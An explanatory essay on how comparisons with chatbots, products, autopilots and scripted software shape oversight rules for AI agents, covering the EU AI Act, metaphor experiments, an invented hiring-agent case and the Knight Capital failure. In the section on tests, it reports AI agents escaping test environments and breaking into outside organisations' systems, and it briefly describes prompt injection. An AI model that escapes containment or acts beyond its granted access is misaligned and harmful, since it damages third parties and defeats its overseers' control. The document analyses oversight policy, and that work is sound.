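# How analogies to earlier systems shape oversight rules for AI agents

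## How does a comparison with an older system become an oversight rule?

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to pursue a goal over many steps. Unlike a chatbot, which answers a question and waits for the next one, an agent can open websites, run programs, move files and spend money before anyone has read any of its output. Lawmakers, regulators and AI companies therefore have to decide who watches an agent, who approves its actions, who can stop it and who is responsible for any damage. Oversight means those four jobs, and an oversight rule is any law, official guideline, company policy or product default that assigns them.

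People who write oversight rules for AI agents usually have an earlier system in mind, such as a chatbot, an office program, an aircraft autopilot, a car that steers itself on the motorway, or a drone. Each of these systems had its own rules, which depended on facts about the system or the person overseeing it, for instance that a pilot had trained for the job or that a clerk had time to check the output. Such a fact is called an oversight assumption, and the rule works as long as the assumption holds. Rule-writers seldom write these assumptions down, so it is easy to borrow a rule and overlook the assumption behind it.

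### What an agent does, and where a person can step in

An agent consists of a model, tools, a memory and instructions. The model, usually a large language model, takes in text and produces more text. The memory is a record of the task so far, often with stored notes about the user. The instructions come from the developer, the business running the agent and the user. Ordinary software connects these parts in a loop. It gives the model the instructions, the memory and the latest results, and the model writes either a final answer or a request to use a tool. If the model requests a tool, the software carries out the request, adds the result to the memory and calls the model again. A small errand may take a dozen turns of this loop, and a programming job may take hundreds.

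Suppose a user asks an agent to book a trip to Lisbon, arriving by Tuesday evening, for under 900 euros. The agent first writes a plan, which a person could easily read and correct because nothing has happened yet. The agent then searches several travel sites. A person could watch this too, but few would want to, since people use an agent to avoid that work. During the search, the agent rejects a direct flight at 910 euros and chooses a cheaper one with a forty-minute connection in Madrid. This decision is the most likely to spoil the trip, yet it is hardly visible. Next, the agent enters the traveller's name and passport number into the airline's form and reaches the payment button, which is the obvious place to ask for approval. The person approving the purchase sees a price and some flight times, but not the direct flight that the agent rejected.

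After paying, the agent reserves a hotel, fills in the calendar and emails a colleague about the dates. The user can delete a calendar entry in a second. Cancelling the hotel may be free until the weekend, and the airline may refund the fare minus a fee or not at all, but nobody can take back the email or the passport number. Stopping the agent halfway has its own risk, because a traveller with a flight and no hotel may be worse off than one with neither. A half-finished errand often has no "safe state", the engineering term for a condition in which a halted system does no further harm.

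If the software needs the user's approval before it can pay, the user is a human in the loop. If the agent pays by itself while the user follows along and can intervene, the user is a human on the loop. During a single errand, the same person can be in the loop for the payment and on the loop for the search. Both arrangements need the person's attention, but people check an automated system less carefully when it usually works, a decline called automation complacency. Oversight can therefore get worse as an agent becomes more reliable. For example, someone who has approved forty correct bookings is likely to read the forty-first less carefully.

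### How a comparison carries conclusions with it

Someone who draws an analogy matches the features of something familiar with those of something new, then carries over conclusions that hold for the familiar thing. *Narrative Frames* (Stone, 2026), a study of how to classify the metaphors in AI policy debates, calls these conclusions entailments, a term from George Lakoff and Mark Johnson's theory of metaphor. Their stock example is the metaphor "argument is war". Anyone who thinks of argument this way will look for attacks, defences and a winner, and may miss the possibility that two people are working something out together.

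When people compare an AI agent with an autopilot, they match the agent to the autopilot, the task to the flight and the user to the pilot. They also know that a pilot monitors the autopilot and takes over when it fails. From this they readily infer a rule that nobody has argued for, that the user should monitor the agent and take over when it fails.

Whether a rule borrowed from an older system is a good one depends on which features the two systems share. A pilot can take over from an autopilot because of training, instruments and a seat at the controls. If an agent's user has equivalents of these, the user can be expected to take over too. Autopilots and agents both run by themselves and have an off switch, but those similarities don't support the conclusion. Most bad analogies in this field rely on a real similarity that the conclusion doesn't depend on.

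*AI is Like… A Literature Review of AI Metaphors* (Maas, 2023) collects 55 analogies for AI, from "brain" to "electricity", and distinguishes five stages at which they affect technology and public policy. The first is innovation, where a metaphor can attract engineers and money to a project or drive them away. Calling the electric car a "computer on wheels" arguably helped to keep engineers working on it after General Motors abandoned its EV1 model. The second is the study of a technology's consequences, where a metaphor suggests which academic disciplines should be involved and which methods they should use. The third is setting the regulatory agenda. Campaigners against blinding lasers and antipersonnel mines gained attention by emphasizing the injuries these weapons cause, but the same approach was less effective for the campaign against "killer robots".

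In Maas's fourth stage, after officials have taken up an issue, comparisons frame how they make policy on it. The early debate about nanotechnology relied heavily on comparisons with asbestos and genetically modified organisms, and an official who describes AI systems as products is already inclined towards applying product safety law. The fifth stage covers legislation and the courts, where a comparison can determine which existing law applies.

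The evidence for the five stages is uneven. Much of what Maas reports about the early stages is historical interpretation. For example, it is hard to know whether electric-car engineers would have given up without their slogan. The effect is easier to see at the last stage, because the classification has legal consequences regardless of what people think of the metaphor.

### Three routes into a rule

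A court or regulator may apply an existing law to a new technology. In the United States, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 shields online services from liability for content that their users supply. Maas explains that if a company's chatbot produces a defamatory sentence, the company's protection under this law may depend on how judges classify the chatbot. Seeing it as a kind of search engine would protect the company to some degree, while seeing it as an "information content provider", the statute's term for whoever creates the material, would expose the company to liability. American courts faced a similar choice in censorship cases about search engines in the mid-2000s, and tended to treat the engines like newspaper editorials.

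Lawyers on opposite sides choose comparisons that help their case, in what Maas calls "battles of analogies". In class actions against the makers of image generators, the plaintiffs called the systems sophisticated collage tools that store compressed copies of artists' work. Critics replied that the models store no such copies and compared them instead to an art inspector who takes every possible measurement of a painting. Copyright infringement seems more likely if the systems resemble a collage tool than if they resemble an inspector.

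A comparison can also become a rule when new rules are drafted. A drafter who needs someone to hold responsible may copy a duty or a role from an older regime. The drafters of drone law, for example, based the remote pilot on aviation's pilot in command, the one person with final responsibility for a flight. Whole institutions can be copied too. Advocates of an international body for AI have modelled their proposals on the International Atomic Energy Agency, the climate panel IPCC and the physics laboratory CERN. Maas argues that each model brings unstated assumptions about which AI problems need global governance and whether a new organisation could handle them.

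The third route does not require an official. A company that builds an agent has to decide what the agent does before it deletes a file or sends a payment, and its designers may copy a default from products they already know. The permission prompt, an agent's request for a person's approval before one action, closely resembles the dialog box in which a phone app requests access to the camera. On an ordinary day, these prompts may govern more agent behaviour than any statute does.

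The three routes differ in how likely a poor comparison is to be challenged. In court, an opposing party has a strong reason to challenge it. A drafter can expect objections if there is a consultation, but need not state in the final text where the duty came from. With a product default, the people who chose the comparison may be the only ones who examine it.

### Does the choice of comparison change what people want?

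Claims about the power of metaphor in politics often rest on experiments about crime. In *Metaphors We Think With*, Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2011) gave 485 students a short report on rising crime in Addison, an invented city. Half read that crime was a wild beast preying on the city, and half that it was a virus infecting the city. Both versions gave the same figures, including a rise in murders from 330 to more than 500 in three years. The students wrote down what Addison should do, and two coders, blind to which version each student had read, sorted the answers into enforcement (police, prisons, harsher penalties) and social reform (schools, the economy, the causes of crime). Enforcement accounted for 74% of the answers from the beast group and 56% from the virus group. When asked which part of the report had influenced them most, only 15 students pointed to the metaphor, and most of the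 others cited the statistics.

Four online experiments followed. In one, the two versions differed by a single word in the opening sentence, and the gap was still 71% to 54%. It disappeared when participants gave a synonym for "beast" or "virus" and then read a report containing neither word, so exposure to the word alone does not explain the result. In another experiment, participants chose which aspect of Addison to investigate further, and 40% of those who had read about a beast chose policing or prisons, compared with 22% of those who had read about a virus. There was no such difference when the metaphor came in the last sentence, and Thibodeau and Boroditsky concluded that an early metaphor works by organising whatever people read after it. *Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning* (Thibodeau and Boroditsky, 2013) reported further experiments in which an effect appeared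 even when participants could compare a list of ready-made policies.

In *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?*, Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers (2014) doubted the earlier findings. The earlier studies had no version without the beast and virus metaphors, so it was impossible to tell how either group differed from people who had read a plain report. The text also contained other imagery, such as weakened "defense systems", that might have produced the effect. So they added a version that called crime a "problem", wrote a text without the supporting imagery, and ran one experiment in the Netherlands and three in the United States.

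None of the four experiments showed an effect of the metaphor. The first three, with about 250 people each, could have missed a small effect, so the researchers ran the fourth with 1,026. In that experiment, 53% of those who read crime described as a "beast" ranked an enforcement measure first, compared with 55% for "virus" and 56% for "problem". In the two experiments that measured opinion before and after, reading about crime moved people towards enforcement whichever version they saw.

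Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2015), in *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape*, later reported that opinion about crime had shifted overall and that the metaphors still influenced people's reasoning. They stressed that such research needs up-to-date opinion norms and carefully controlled materials. They may be right, but an effect that depends this much on materials and timing, and that did not appear in a sample of a thousand, is a weak basis for a theory of regulation. Even in the original experiment, most of the virus group wanted enforcement.

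Metaphors may persuade people more about AI agents than about crime, since most people already have opinions about crime. Stone argues that metaphors persuade most when the subject is complex and unfamiliar to the audience, and gives AI as an example. We cannot settle this from the crime studies. There is also some evidence that officials and engineers think of AI differently. Krafft and colleagues, whose work Maas cites, found that AI researchers tend to define AI by its technical function, while policymakers are more likely than researchers to define it by human-like performance.

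Oversight rules depend less on the outcome of this debate than one might expect, because an analogy can change who is legally responsible even if its wording changes no reader's opinion. A judge who classes chatbots with search engines changes who is liable for a false statement, and a drafter who copies the pilot's role into a rule for AI agents changes who faces a penalty.

### The legal argument over analogy

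Lawyers have also argued over such comparisons, most sharply about autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a further human decision. In "Autonomous Weapon Systems and the Limits of Analogy" (2018), the American law professor Rebecca Crootof examined the leading comparisons, which likened these systems to ordinary weapons, combatants, child soldiers and animals used in war. The comparisons have very different consequences under the law of armed conflict. Crootof argued that each one misdescribes a legally important trait. Calling the system a weapon understates its capacity for independent action, while the other three comparisons overstate it. She concluded that states need to write new law to supplement existing law where no analogy can stretch it far enough.

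A milder form of the same problem arises when an agent that books travel mistakenly chooses a forty-minute connection in Madrid. Comparing the agent to a tool or an employee doesn't establish who should have caught the mistake. The tool comparison makes it seem that the user chose the connection, which the user did not do. The employee comparison makes the agent seem to have its own judgement, for which someone else might answer, but the agent cannot be disciplined or sued.

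Crootof accepts that analogy lets existing law reach a new technology and so reduces the area with no law at all. But she worries, as she has also argued with the legal scholar BJ Ard, that a comparison that serves an immediate purpose "may gloss over critical distinctions" in how a technology works or how people use it, and later become the settled understanding. Maas describes a related failure, "governance misspecification", in which lawmakers regulate a stand-in for the thing they care about and the stand-in stops matching it. For example, the US export controls of the 1990s set thresholds for "high-performance computers" as though computers would hardly improve. The Outer Space Treaty restricts placing nuclear weapons in orbit, but Soviet engineers later developed a system that could carry them through space without technically placing them in orbit.

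The case for analogy is mostly practical. Judges in common law countries reason from precedent, and a court deciding a dispute cannot wait for a legislature to study agents. Extending a law is usually easier than passing one. Analogy also lets people who disagree about first principles agree on a particular case, which legal theorists call an incompletely theorized agreement. The need for analogy is even greater in international law, because negotiating or amending a treaty can take years. According to *Why Metaphors Matter in AI Law and Policy*, The Regulatory Review's summary of Maas's work, he himself accepts that regulators and courts probably have to compare AI with earlier technologies.

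That concession seems right, and the accident records of older systems give another reason to make it for agents. A rule-writer who refused every comparison would have to relearn from new accidents what aviation and the car industry have already learned about people who supervise machines. By Crootof's argument, whoever borrows a rule must still identify the trait it depended on and show that the new system has it. Maas similarly proposes that policymakers ask what other metaphors they could have used, what each one obscures and which institutions it puts in charge.

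### A new name for the same rules

Names and comparisons are easy to confuse, and a recent US executive order helps show the difference. On September 29, 2026, President Donald Trump signed *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (The White House, 2026), which directs federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence". According to *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026), he had already pitched the name at the United Nations, arguing that "artificial" made the technology sound fake. AI researchers, however, normally use the term for a hypothetical intellect that surpasses the best human minds in nearly every field.

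The executive order that renamed AI "Super Intelligence" (SI) added no new oversight rules. The law firm Wiley Rein (2026), in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”*, notes that the order defines SI by reference to the definition of AI already in the US Code, which covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions in pursuit of objectives set by people. Existing statutes, regulations, contracts and grants did not change, so anyone with a duty under federal law to supervise an AI system on September 28 still had that duty on September 30. Use of the new term has also been inconsistent. In December, Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, found both terms on the websites of the State Department and the Department of Energy, and California's governor has ordered his state's agencies to keep using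 "artificial intelligence".

The name could still matter through the legal definition. The order gave Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days to draft a statutory definition of SI, with possible changes to the existing definition of AI. If Congress passes a definition with a different scope, every federal rule that relies on it would cover a different set of systems. Wiley Rein also sees possible complications if federal terms diverge from those in state laws, industry standards and company compliance programmes. Maas cautions more generally that courts in many countries give statutory terms their ordinary meaning, so a word chosen for how it sounds can end up deciding a case. Until something like this happens, an overseer's duties depend on the text of the rule, whatever the government calls the technology.

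### Four questions for every predecessor

A test for borrowed oversight rules therefore has to look past the label, and past general resemblance too, to the assumption underneath. Four questions do this, and they apply equally to a chatbot, an autopilot and a drone:

1. What did the rule ask of the human?
2. What fact made that workable?
3. Does the fact hold for agents?
4. What follows if it does not?

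In an office, a manager may have to approve any purchase above a set amount. The manager can judge whether a purchase is sensible because requests are few, the manager knows roughly what things cost, and the employee can explain what the alternatives were. If the same rule is applied to an AI agent that books travel, the user still knows what a flight to Lisbon should cost. But the user may not learn about the alternatives, since the approval screen shows the flight the agent picked and leaves out the one it rejected.

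The fourth question then has several possible answers. The company could supply the missing fact by showing the rejected flights beside the chosen one. It could ask for approval earlier, when the agent has a shortlist but hasn't bought anything. Or it could drop approval for small purchases and rely on a spending cap and refundable fares, which protect the user even when nobody is paying attention.

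## What goes wrong when agents are governed like chatbots or ordinary products?

A chatbot produces text, and a person decides what to do with it, so oversight of a chatbot can rely on its reader. In most office work, nothing happens until someone acts on the text. If a chatbot invents a court case, for example, the invention does no damage in court until a lawyer puts it into a filing, and the lawyer can look it up first. The reader is not a complete safeguard, since some text, such as encouragement to self-harm, can hurt the person reading it.

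Product-safety law relies on the fact that a product such as a lift or a toy stays much the same between the manufacturer's tests and the customer's use. The manufacturer can therefore check it once, before sale, and print instructions. The law requires little of the customer beyond following them.

The European Union's AI Act, often described as the first comprehensive AI law, combines these two ideas. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed, but the systems that fit it most easily, such as credit-scoring models, resemble chatbots in that they produce an output for someone else to use. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) object in *Regulating AI Agents* that agents are not "static artifacts whose impact is necessarily mediated by human users". An agent can send an email without anyone reading it first, and its owner can give it new work and new tools long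 after the sale.

### How the Act sorts systems and assigns duties

The Act bans a few practices, such as some forms of social scoring, and sets heavy duties for systems that it classes as high-risk. Certain other systems only have to disclose that they are AI, and the rest have almost no duties. *AI Act Update* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Skadden, describes two ways a system can be classed as high-risk. One covers AI that serves as a safety component in products such as lifts, toys and vehicles. The other covers AI intended for a purpose listed in the Act's Annex III, which has eight areas, including employment, education and the administration of justice. A system on that list can still be exempt from the high-risk class if it poses no significant risk, for example because it does not "materially influence the outcome" of a decision.

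The class depends much more on what the system is for than on what it can do. This works well for a narrow product such as a CV-ranking program, because the seller knows what the program is for.

No regulator has to approve a system before it goes on sale. The company behind it decides which class the system belongs to, works out which duties follow, judges whether it has met them and, if the system is high-risk, enters it in an EU database. Outside assessors are involved only in limited circumstances. Even experts find it hard to classify systems. Gardhouse and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which the AppliedAI Initiative could not conclusively classify nearly 40% of 106 uses of AI.

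The Act then divides the work between a provider, which develops a system or puts it on the market, and a deployer, which uses it in its own work. Article 14(1) requires providers to design high-risk systems so that they can be "effectively overseen by natural persons during the period in which they ...". The provider may build the oversight measures into the system or specify measures for the deployer to carry out.

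Article 26 gives deployers a shorter list of duties: they must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, monitor the system in line with the provider's instructions, and suspend it if a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights appears. Gardhouse and colleagues see a gap between the two articles. A provider must tell deployers how to oversee the system, but no provision expressly requires deployers to put those measures in place. The deployer's general duty to follow the instructions for use is enough to cover a simple measure that the provider writes into them, such as "have a person read every rejection letter". Relying on that duty is much less convincing for a monitoring system that a small business would have to build and staff, and Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that it extends that far.

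None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They start on 2 December 2027 for the Annex III uses, which include hiring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products, according to the European Parliament's timeline, *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026). EU legislators postponed both dates in a 2026 amendment called the Digital Omnibus on AI, partly because the technical standards meant to turn the Act's general requirements into specifications engineers can follow were not ready. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and argues that the EU mainly gave itself more time.

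### An email agent starts screening job applicants

According to Gardhouse and colleagues, the Act tacitly assumes that someone can say at deployment where a system begins and ends, that its risks then stay fairly stable, and that responsibility divides cleanly among the people involved. They accept that these assumptions may work for conventional AI. An invented case can help show how well each one holds for an agent.

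In January 2028, with the hiring rules in force, a furniture maker with twelve employees subscribes to a general-purpose office agent, which the vendor built on a larger company's model. For some months the agent reads the firm's inbox, files invoices and drafts replies to customers. In May the firm advertises for an office manager, and 140 applications arrive in the same inbox. In one sentence, the owner asks the agent to pick the ten best candidates and politely turn down the others. The agent reads the CVs, looks the applicants up online, ranks them and sends 130 rejections before lunch.

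In January it was easy to say what this system was and what it was for. The owner's sentence in May moved it into one of the Act's high-risk areas, even though the firm hadn't bought or installed anything and had no reason to open the manual. A guide for developers from AAIF, the Agentic AI Foundation, gives nearly the same example: a document summariser becomes a different use case once someone connects it to hiring records and asks it to rank applicants.

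Who now has the provider's duties depends on what the seller wrote months earlier. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026), published in May, cover general-purpose systems in some detail, and Gardhouse and colleagues welcome the clarity. If the seller advertised the agent for every kind of office work and excluded nothing, the agent counted as high-risk from the start, even while it was filing invoices. A disclaimer about hiring in the terms of service does not help if the seller's other materials show that hiring is a feasible and foreseeable use.

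The result is odder if the seller ruled out hiring in its instructions, contracts and terms. Under Article 25, someone who changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk becomes its provider. On that reading, the furniture maker has taken on a manufacturer's duties by typing a sentence. The original provider would normally have to help by handing over technical documentation, explaining known failures and giving access for testing. But the 2026 amendment lifts this duty where the original provider has "clearly specified" that nobody should adapt the system for high-risk use, so a seller that took this precaution would not have to help the furniture maker.

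According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the draft guidelines state that human involvement does not change a system's intended purpose, so it would not help the owner that a human will interview the ten candidates and make the final choice. The exception for systems that do not materially influence the outcome also seems unlikely to help, because the agent's ranking determined the outcome for the 130 people already rejected.

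The guidelines stop sellers from drawing the system's boundary wherever it suits them. But they are still a draft, and even the final version will not be binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. Even with the guidelines, a furniture maker may still not notice that an ordinary request has changed the firm's legal position.

### How much a check before sale can reveal

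Anthropic's experiments with an office vending machine, which Gardhouse and colleagues retell, suggest that an agent's performance depends heavily on where it works. In the first, Anthropic's model Claude managed the stock and prices. It sold metal cubes below cost and gave steep discounts to employees who asked for them. Later, with improved models, better oversight tools and a second agent acting as "CEO", the shop did much better in Anthropic's offices. The same system then went to the *Wall Street Journal*, where it lost more than $1,000, gave away a PlayStation and ordered live fish. These are only two anecdotes, but the successful trial in Anthropic's offices would have been a poor guide to how the system performed at the newspaper.

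Similarly, the furniture maker's agent may be excellent with invoices and bad with CVs. After months of correspondence, its stored notes could also describe the sort of person the owner likes dealing with, and no test before the sale could have shown whether such notes would bias its ranking of applicants. Amazon once abandoned a recruitment tool because it marked down CVs that mentioned women's activities, a pattern it had picked up from past hiring data. But Amazon only had to examine a tool with one job. The Act permits providers to use sensitive data, such as ethnicity, to look for this kind of bias, but on the expectation that they will bring the data in, measure the bias, correct it and delete the data. An agent that keeps acquiring notes and tasks would need this check repeatedly.

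An agent's accuracy is also hard to measure. Article 15 requires providers of high-risk systems to declare how accurate those systems are. A lender can compare credit scores with records of who repaid, but there is no list of correct answers for "the ten best candidates", and the whole task of searching for people, ranking them and writing to them is even harder to check.

The Act does require providers to manage risks continuously (Article 9) and to keep a system's performance consistent throughout its life (Article 15). But the updates can be too slow for agents. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that providers can generally meet their duties to update risk assessments with periodic reports, whereas an owner can change an agent's job at any time. The Act also requires certain deployers to carry out a separate assessment of effects on fundamental rights before they start using a high-risk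 system. This requirement applies mainly to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and users of credit and insurance scoring, but not to private employers that screen applicants.

### Who answers to a rejected applicant?

Suppose one of the 130, who took two years off to care for a parent, asks why the firm turned her down. The model may have marked her down for the gap. The agent company may have instructed the model to prefer unbroken employment, or an outside search tool may have found a page about somebody else with the same name. The owner may also have added that the new manager should "fit in". When AI contributes to a decision that significantly affects someone, Article 86 entitles that person to a clear explanation of the AI's role from the deployer, but here the deployer knows less about that role than the other parties do.

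Gardhouse and colleagues call this a many-hands problem. The model's maker has most of the technical knowledge, while the deployer knows the circumstances, and each depends on what the others disclose. The supplier of the search tool is neither a model provider nor a system provider, so the Act reaches it mostly through contracts. Providers must report serious incidents once they can establish a causal link to their system, but that link is hard to establish when several components together caused the harm. The Commission's AI Office supervises the agent if one company makes both the agent and the model, but when two companies make them, as here, the job generally falls to a national market surveillance authority. The applicant cannot sue under the AI Act, though other EU law may give her a claim.

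Product law already deals with long supply chains, but agents may be harder to regulate than cars because a model's developer may not know how it will be used. A company that makes brakes knows that they will go into a vehicle and what the vehicle needs from them, whereas the company that trained the furniture maker's model did not know that it would help choose an office manager. I think this is the most damaging of the three criticisms, because better classification would not fix the problem. Someone would have to pass the missing information along the chain quickly enough for the furniture maker to use it.

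Article 14 also reflects its origins in systems that only produce outputs. Providers must enable the overseer to interpret an output correctly, to "disregard, override or reverse" it, and to press a stop button, which Gardhouse and colleagues think is often ill-suited to agents. The owner can disregard a ranking, but 130 emails have already gone out, and the firm can at best send 130 corrections. If the agent had left the rejections as drafts, it would only have produced outputs at that step, as a chatbot does, and the owner could have overridden them, though someone would still have had to read them.

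### Tests that reached other people's systems

A check before sale makes sense only if the system can do little harm before the check. A lift being tested in the manufacturer's tower endangers the engineers at most, and the AI Act accordingly exempts research activities. In the summer of 2026, two AI companies reported tests in which this assumption failed. Constantin (2026) recounts in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that an OpenAI agent escaped from its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. A model from Anthropic gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. None of the four victims had bought or deployed the system that broke in.

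Both companies gave the Commission documents voluntarily. The AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, described the requests in October without naming the companies. She said the requests covered security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how models are used. The security questions included whether companies run their models in environments the models cannot escape.

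As of 6 December, the Commission had not opened a formal investigation. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, relays a Bloomberg report that proceedings could begin in December or slip to January. A Commission spokesperson said only that officials were assessing the companies' replies. The Commission also wanted to know whether the breaches had affected any organisation based in the EU. Since 2 August, it has had the power to fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales if it finds an infringement.

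The legal dispute is about the research exemption. Some lawyers argue that it covers both incidents because both happened during testing. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the incidents could instead count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. The structure of the Act gives this second view some support, because companies must notify the AI Office when they expect a model still in training to cross the threshold for "systemic risk", the Act's term for large-scale dangers from the most capable models. Since companies already have duties while a model is in training, it is hard to argue that everything before the sale is private. But a duty to notify the regulator is very different from a duty to keep a test sealed, and a court may be unwilling to infer the second from the first.

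The Act has national authorities oversee trials that a company deliberately runs in the real world. A laboratory test that gets out by accident doesn't fit that arrangement, or the assumption that research affects nobody outside the lab. For agents, it would make more sense to base the duty on what a test can reach. An agent with no route to the internet could keep the exemption, while one with a possible route would need containment and someone watching it, whether or not the company meant to sell it.

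### How far the existing rules can stretch

Defenders of the AI Act can point to its definition of an AI system, which already refers to "varying levels of autonomy", though it doesn't grade them. The definition also covers systems that adapt after deployment and outputs that influence "physical or virtual environments". The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* says that agents are not a separate category and that the existing definitions cover them. Agents must therefore obey the Act's bans on harmful manipulation, and since August 2026 those that deal with people have also had to meet its transparency rules. However, the Commission calls its thinking on agents "only preliminary", and MLex's *EU Commission’s preliminary views on AI agents raise legal applicability question* reports that Virkkunen's account of it left doubt about whether agents always qualify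 as AI systems.

Most of them surely do, and Gardhouse and colleagues agree, but their complaint is about fit. On that point, the defenders' better argument is that Article 14 sets a goal and leaves the means open. It doesn't require oversight to consist of a person reading outputs. The provider of an office agent could hold back any message that refuses somebody a job, limit how many people the agent may contact in an hour, or ask the owner to confirm any request that involves hiring. That last measure would have caught the furniture maker's problem in May. But until the standards exist, this openness is also a weakness, because each provider decides for itself what counts as effective oversight.

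For the most capable models, the Commission also published a code of practice in July 2025. Twenty-four companies have signed it, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google but not Meta. Signatories must always assess four dangers, including loss of control. They must test a model with the tools it would have as part of an agent, and consider whether it could evade oversight or collude with other AI systems. Testing only its answers to single questions, as one might with a chatbot, would not be enough. The code is much vaguer about what to do after these assessments. It mentions safeguards for agents but requires no particular one, and according to Gardhouse and colleagues it does not discuss model-level emergency stops or oversight protocols.

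In *Chilling autonomy*, Cihon argues that existing laws on AI, liability, consumer protection and cybercrime already let policymakers steer companies towards agents that people can properly oversee. These laws could help in the cases above. A company that expects to pay for an agent's mistakes has a reason to build in a check, whatever class the agent belongs to, and laws against breaking into computers apply whether or not the agent was on sale. But such laws mostly take effect after the damage, and criminal laws on hacking usually require intent, which would be hard to show when a test has gone wrong. Cihon's argument works best as a reason for companies to take oversight seriously, and the furniture maker would still have to work out which emails to read.

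A proposal by Hacker and Holweg (2026) comes closer to doing so. They recommend a "traffic light" system, in which the authorisation an agent needs depends on the task's operational risk, and a statutory list of legal acts that nobody may delegate to an agent. In the furniture firm, filing an invoice might be green, ranking applicants amber and sending a rejection red. The owner's request in May would then have triggered a check when it mattered, even if nobody at the firm had heard of Annex III.

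## What carries over from rules for automated software, and what does not?

Many programs acted without a person involved at each step long before AI agents did. Payroll programs pay wages overnight, trading algorithms buy and sell shares in a fraction of a second, and web bots copy thousands of pages. People oversee such software mostly by deciding beforehand what it can access and how much it can do. This makes it a closer analogy for AI agents than chatbots are. But setting these limits beforehand is much easier when someone knows what the software will do.

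### Fixed scripts and fixed access rights

Office automation follows a script. Every night at two, a program might open the day's invoices, copy the amounts into a ledger and move the files to an archive. It logs in through a service account, an account that belongs to a program instead of a person. An administrator decides what the account can open and change.

When setting those rights, the administrator is supposed to follow the principle of least privilege, which means granting only the access a task needs. The computer scientists Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out the principle in a 1975 paper, and security standards now routinely include it. The invoice program needs one folder, one ledger and one archive. If a programmer makes a mistake or an attacker takes over the program while everyone is asleep, the damage stays mostly within those three places. Under this rule, the program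 needs little oversight at night because the administrator could list its steps during the day.

Nobody can write that list for an agent that does general office work. The furniture maker's agent read the inbox and answered customers, so it needed permission to read and send email. With those permissions and a web search, it could also reject 130 job applicants. Applying least privilege strictly to the agent's everyday work would not have prevented this. Access rights limit which data and tools a program can use, but the problem at the furniture firm was the purpose the agent used them for. A fixed script has only one purpose, so limiting its access also limits its purpose.

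An administrator who can't predict the agent's steps could grant everything it might need, which is far more than any single task requires. If the administrator grants very little, the agent keeps stopping to ask for more, and the person answering may start to approve requests out of habit. Broad access is also riskier for an agent than for a script. An agent may follow instructions that a stranger has hidden in an email or web page, an attack called prompt injection, whereas the invoice program would copy them into the ledger as text.

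Least privilege still helps if a company grants an agent permissions for one task at a time. The company can issue a credential that expires after an hour and lets the agent read, but not delete, files in one folder. It can also give the agent its own account. If the agent uses its user's login instead, the records may not show which of the two sent an email.

In January 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of America's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), asked the public how to secure AI agents. In February it launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative, and NIST's cybersecurity centre published a concept paper on agent identity and authorisation. In the paper, the centre proposed a demonstration project built on existing standards, such as OAuth, which lets one app act inside another with the user's permission. It also asked how to limit an agent to the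 access it needs, a principle called least privilege, when the agent's actions might not be fully predictable. When comments closed on 2 April, NIST had not produced a standard for agents. Its guidance is in any case voluntary for private companies.

### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

A trading algorithm can send thousands of orders before a person has read one, so regulators rely on numerical limits rather than human approval of each order. The failure of Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares, is the best-known example of what happens when those limits are missing or in the wrong place.

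The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) reconstructed the events in an order of October 2013. Knight was updating its order router, which splits customers' orders into smaller ones and sends them to the market, for a New York Stock Exchange programme starting on 1 August 2012. The new code reused a switch that had once activated a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but had never deleted. In 2005 Knight had moved the code that counted completed trades, so Power Peg could no longer detect when a customer's order was full. In late July a technician missed one of the router's eight servers when installing the new code, and no second technician checked the work.

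From about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived. After the market opened at 9:30, orders for the new programme reached the eighth server and started Power Peg, which kept sending orders to the market long after it should have stopped. Knight's staff then removed the new code from the seven servers that had been working correctly, so Power Peg started on those too.

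In about 45 minutes, the router turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight bought about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and sold another $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own. It lost more than $460 million.

In 2010 the SEC had already adopted a rule meant to prevent this, the market access rule. It requires a broker with direct access to an exchange to have automated checks that reject an order before it goes out if the order would exceed a preset credit or capital threshold, has an unreasonable price or size, or appears to be a duplicate. People choose and review the limits, and the chief executive certifies the controls every year, but during trading the checks don't depend on a person noticing a problem.

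Knight had a $2 million limit on the account where the stray positions piled up, but the SEC found that the firm had not linked that limit to automated controls on its overall exposure. Knight's main monitoring tool showed positions only after the trades had happened. It raised no automatic alarm and did not show the limits, so the person watching had to know them. Knight paid $12 million to settle the case, the first that the SEC brought under the rule.

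Likewise, a spending cap on an agent works if the payment software blocks any payment that would exceed it. A cap in a policy document, or on a dashboard that an employee is supposed to watch, offers little protection, as was the case with Knight's $2 million limit.

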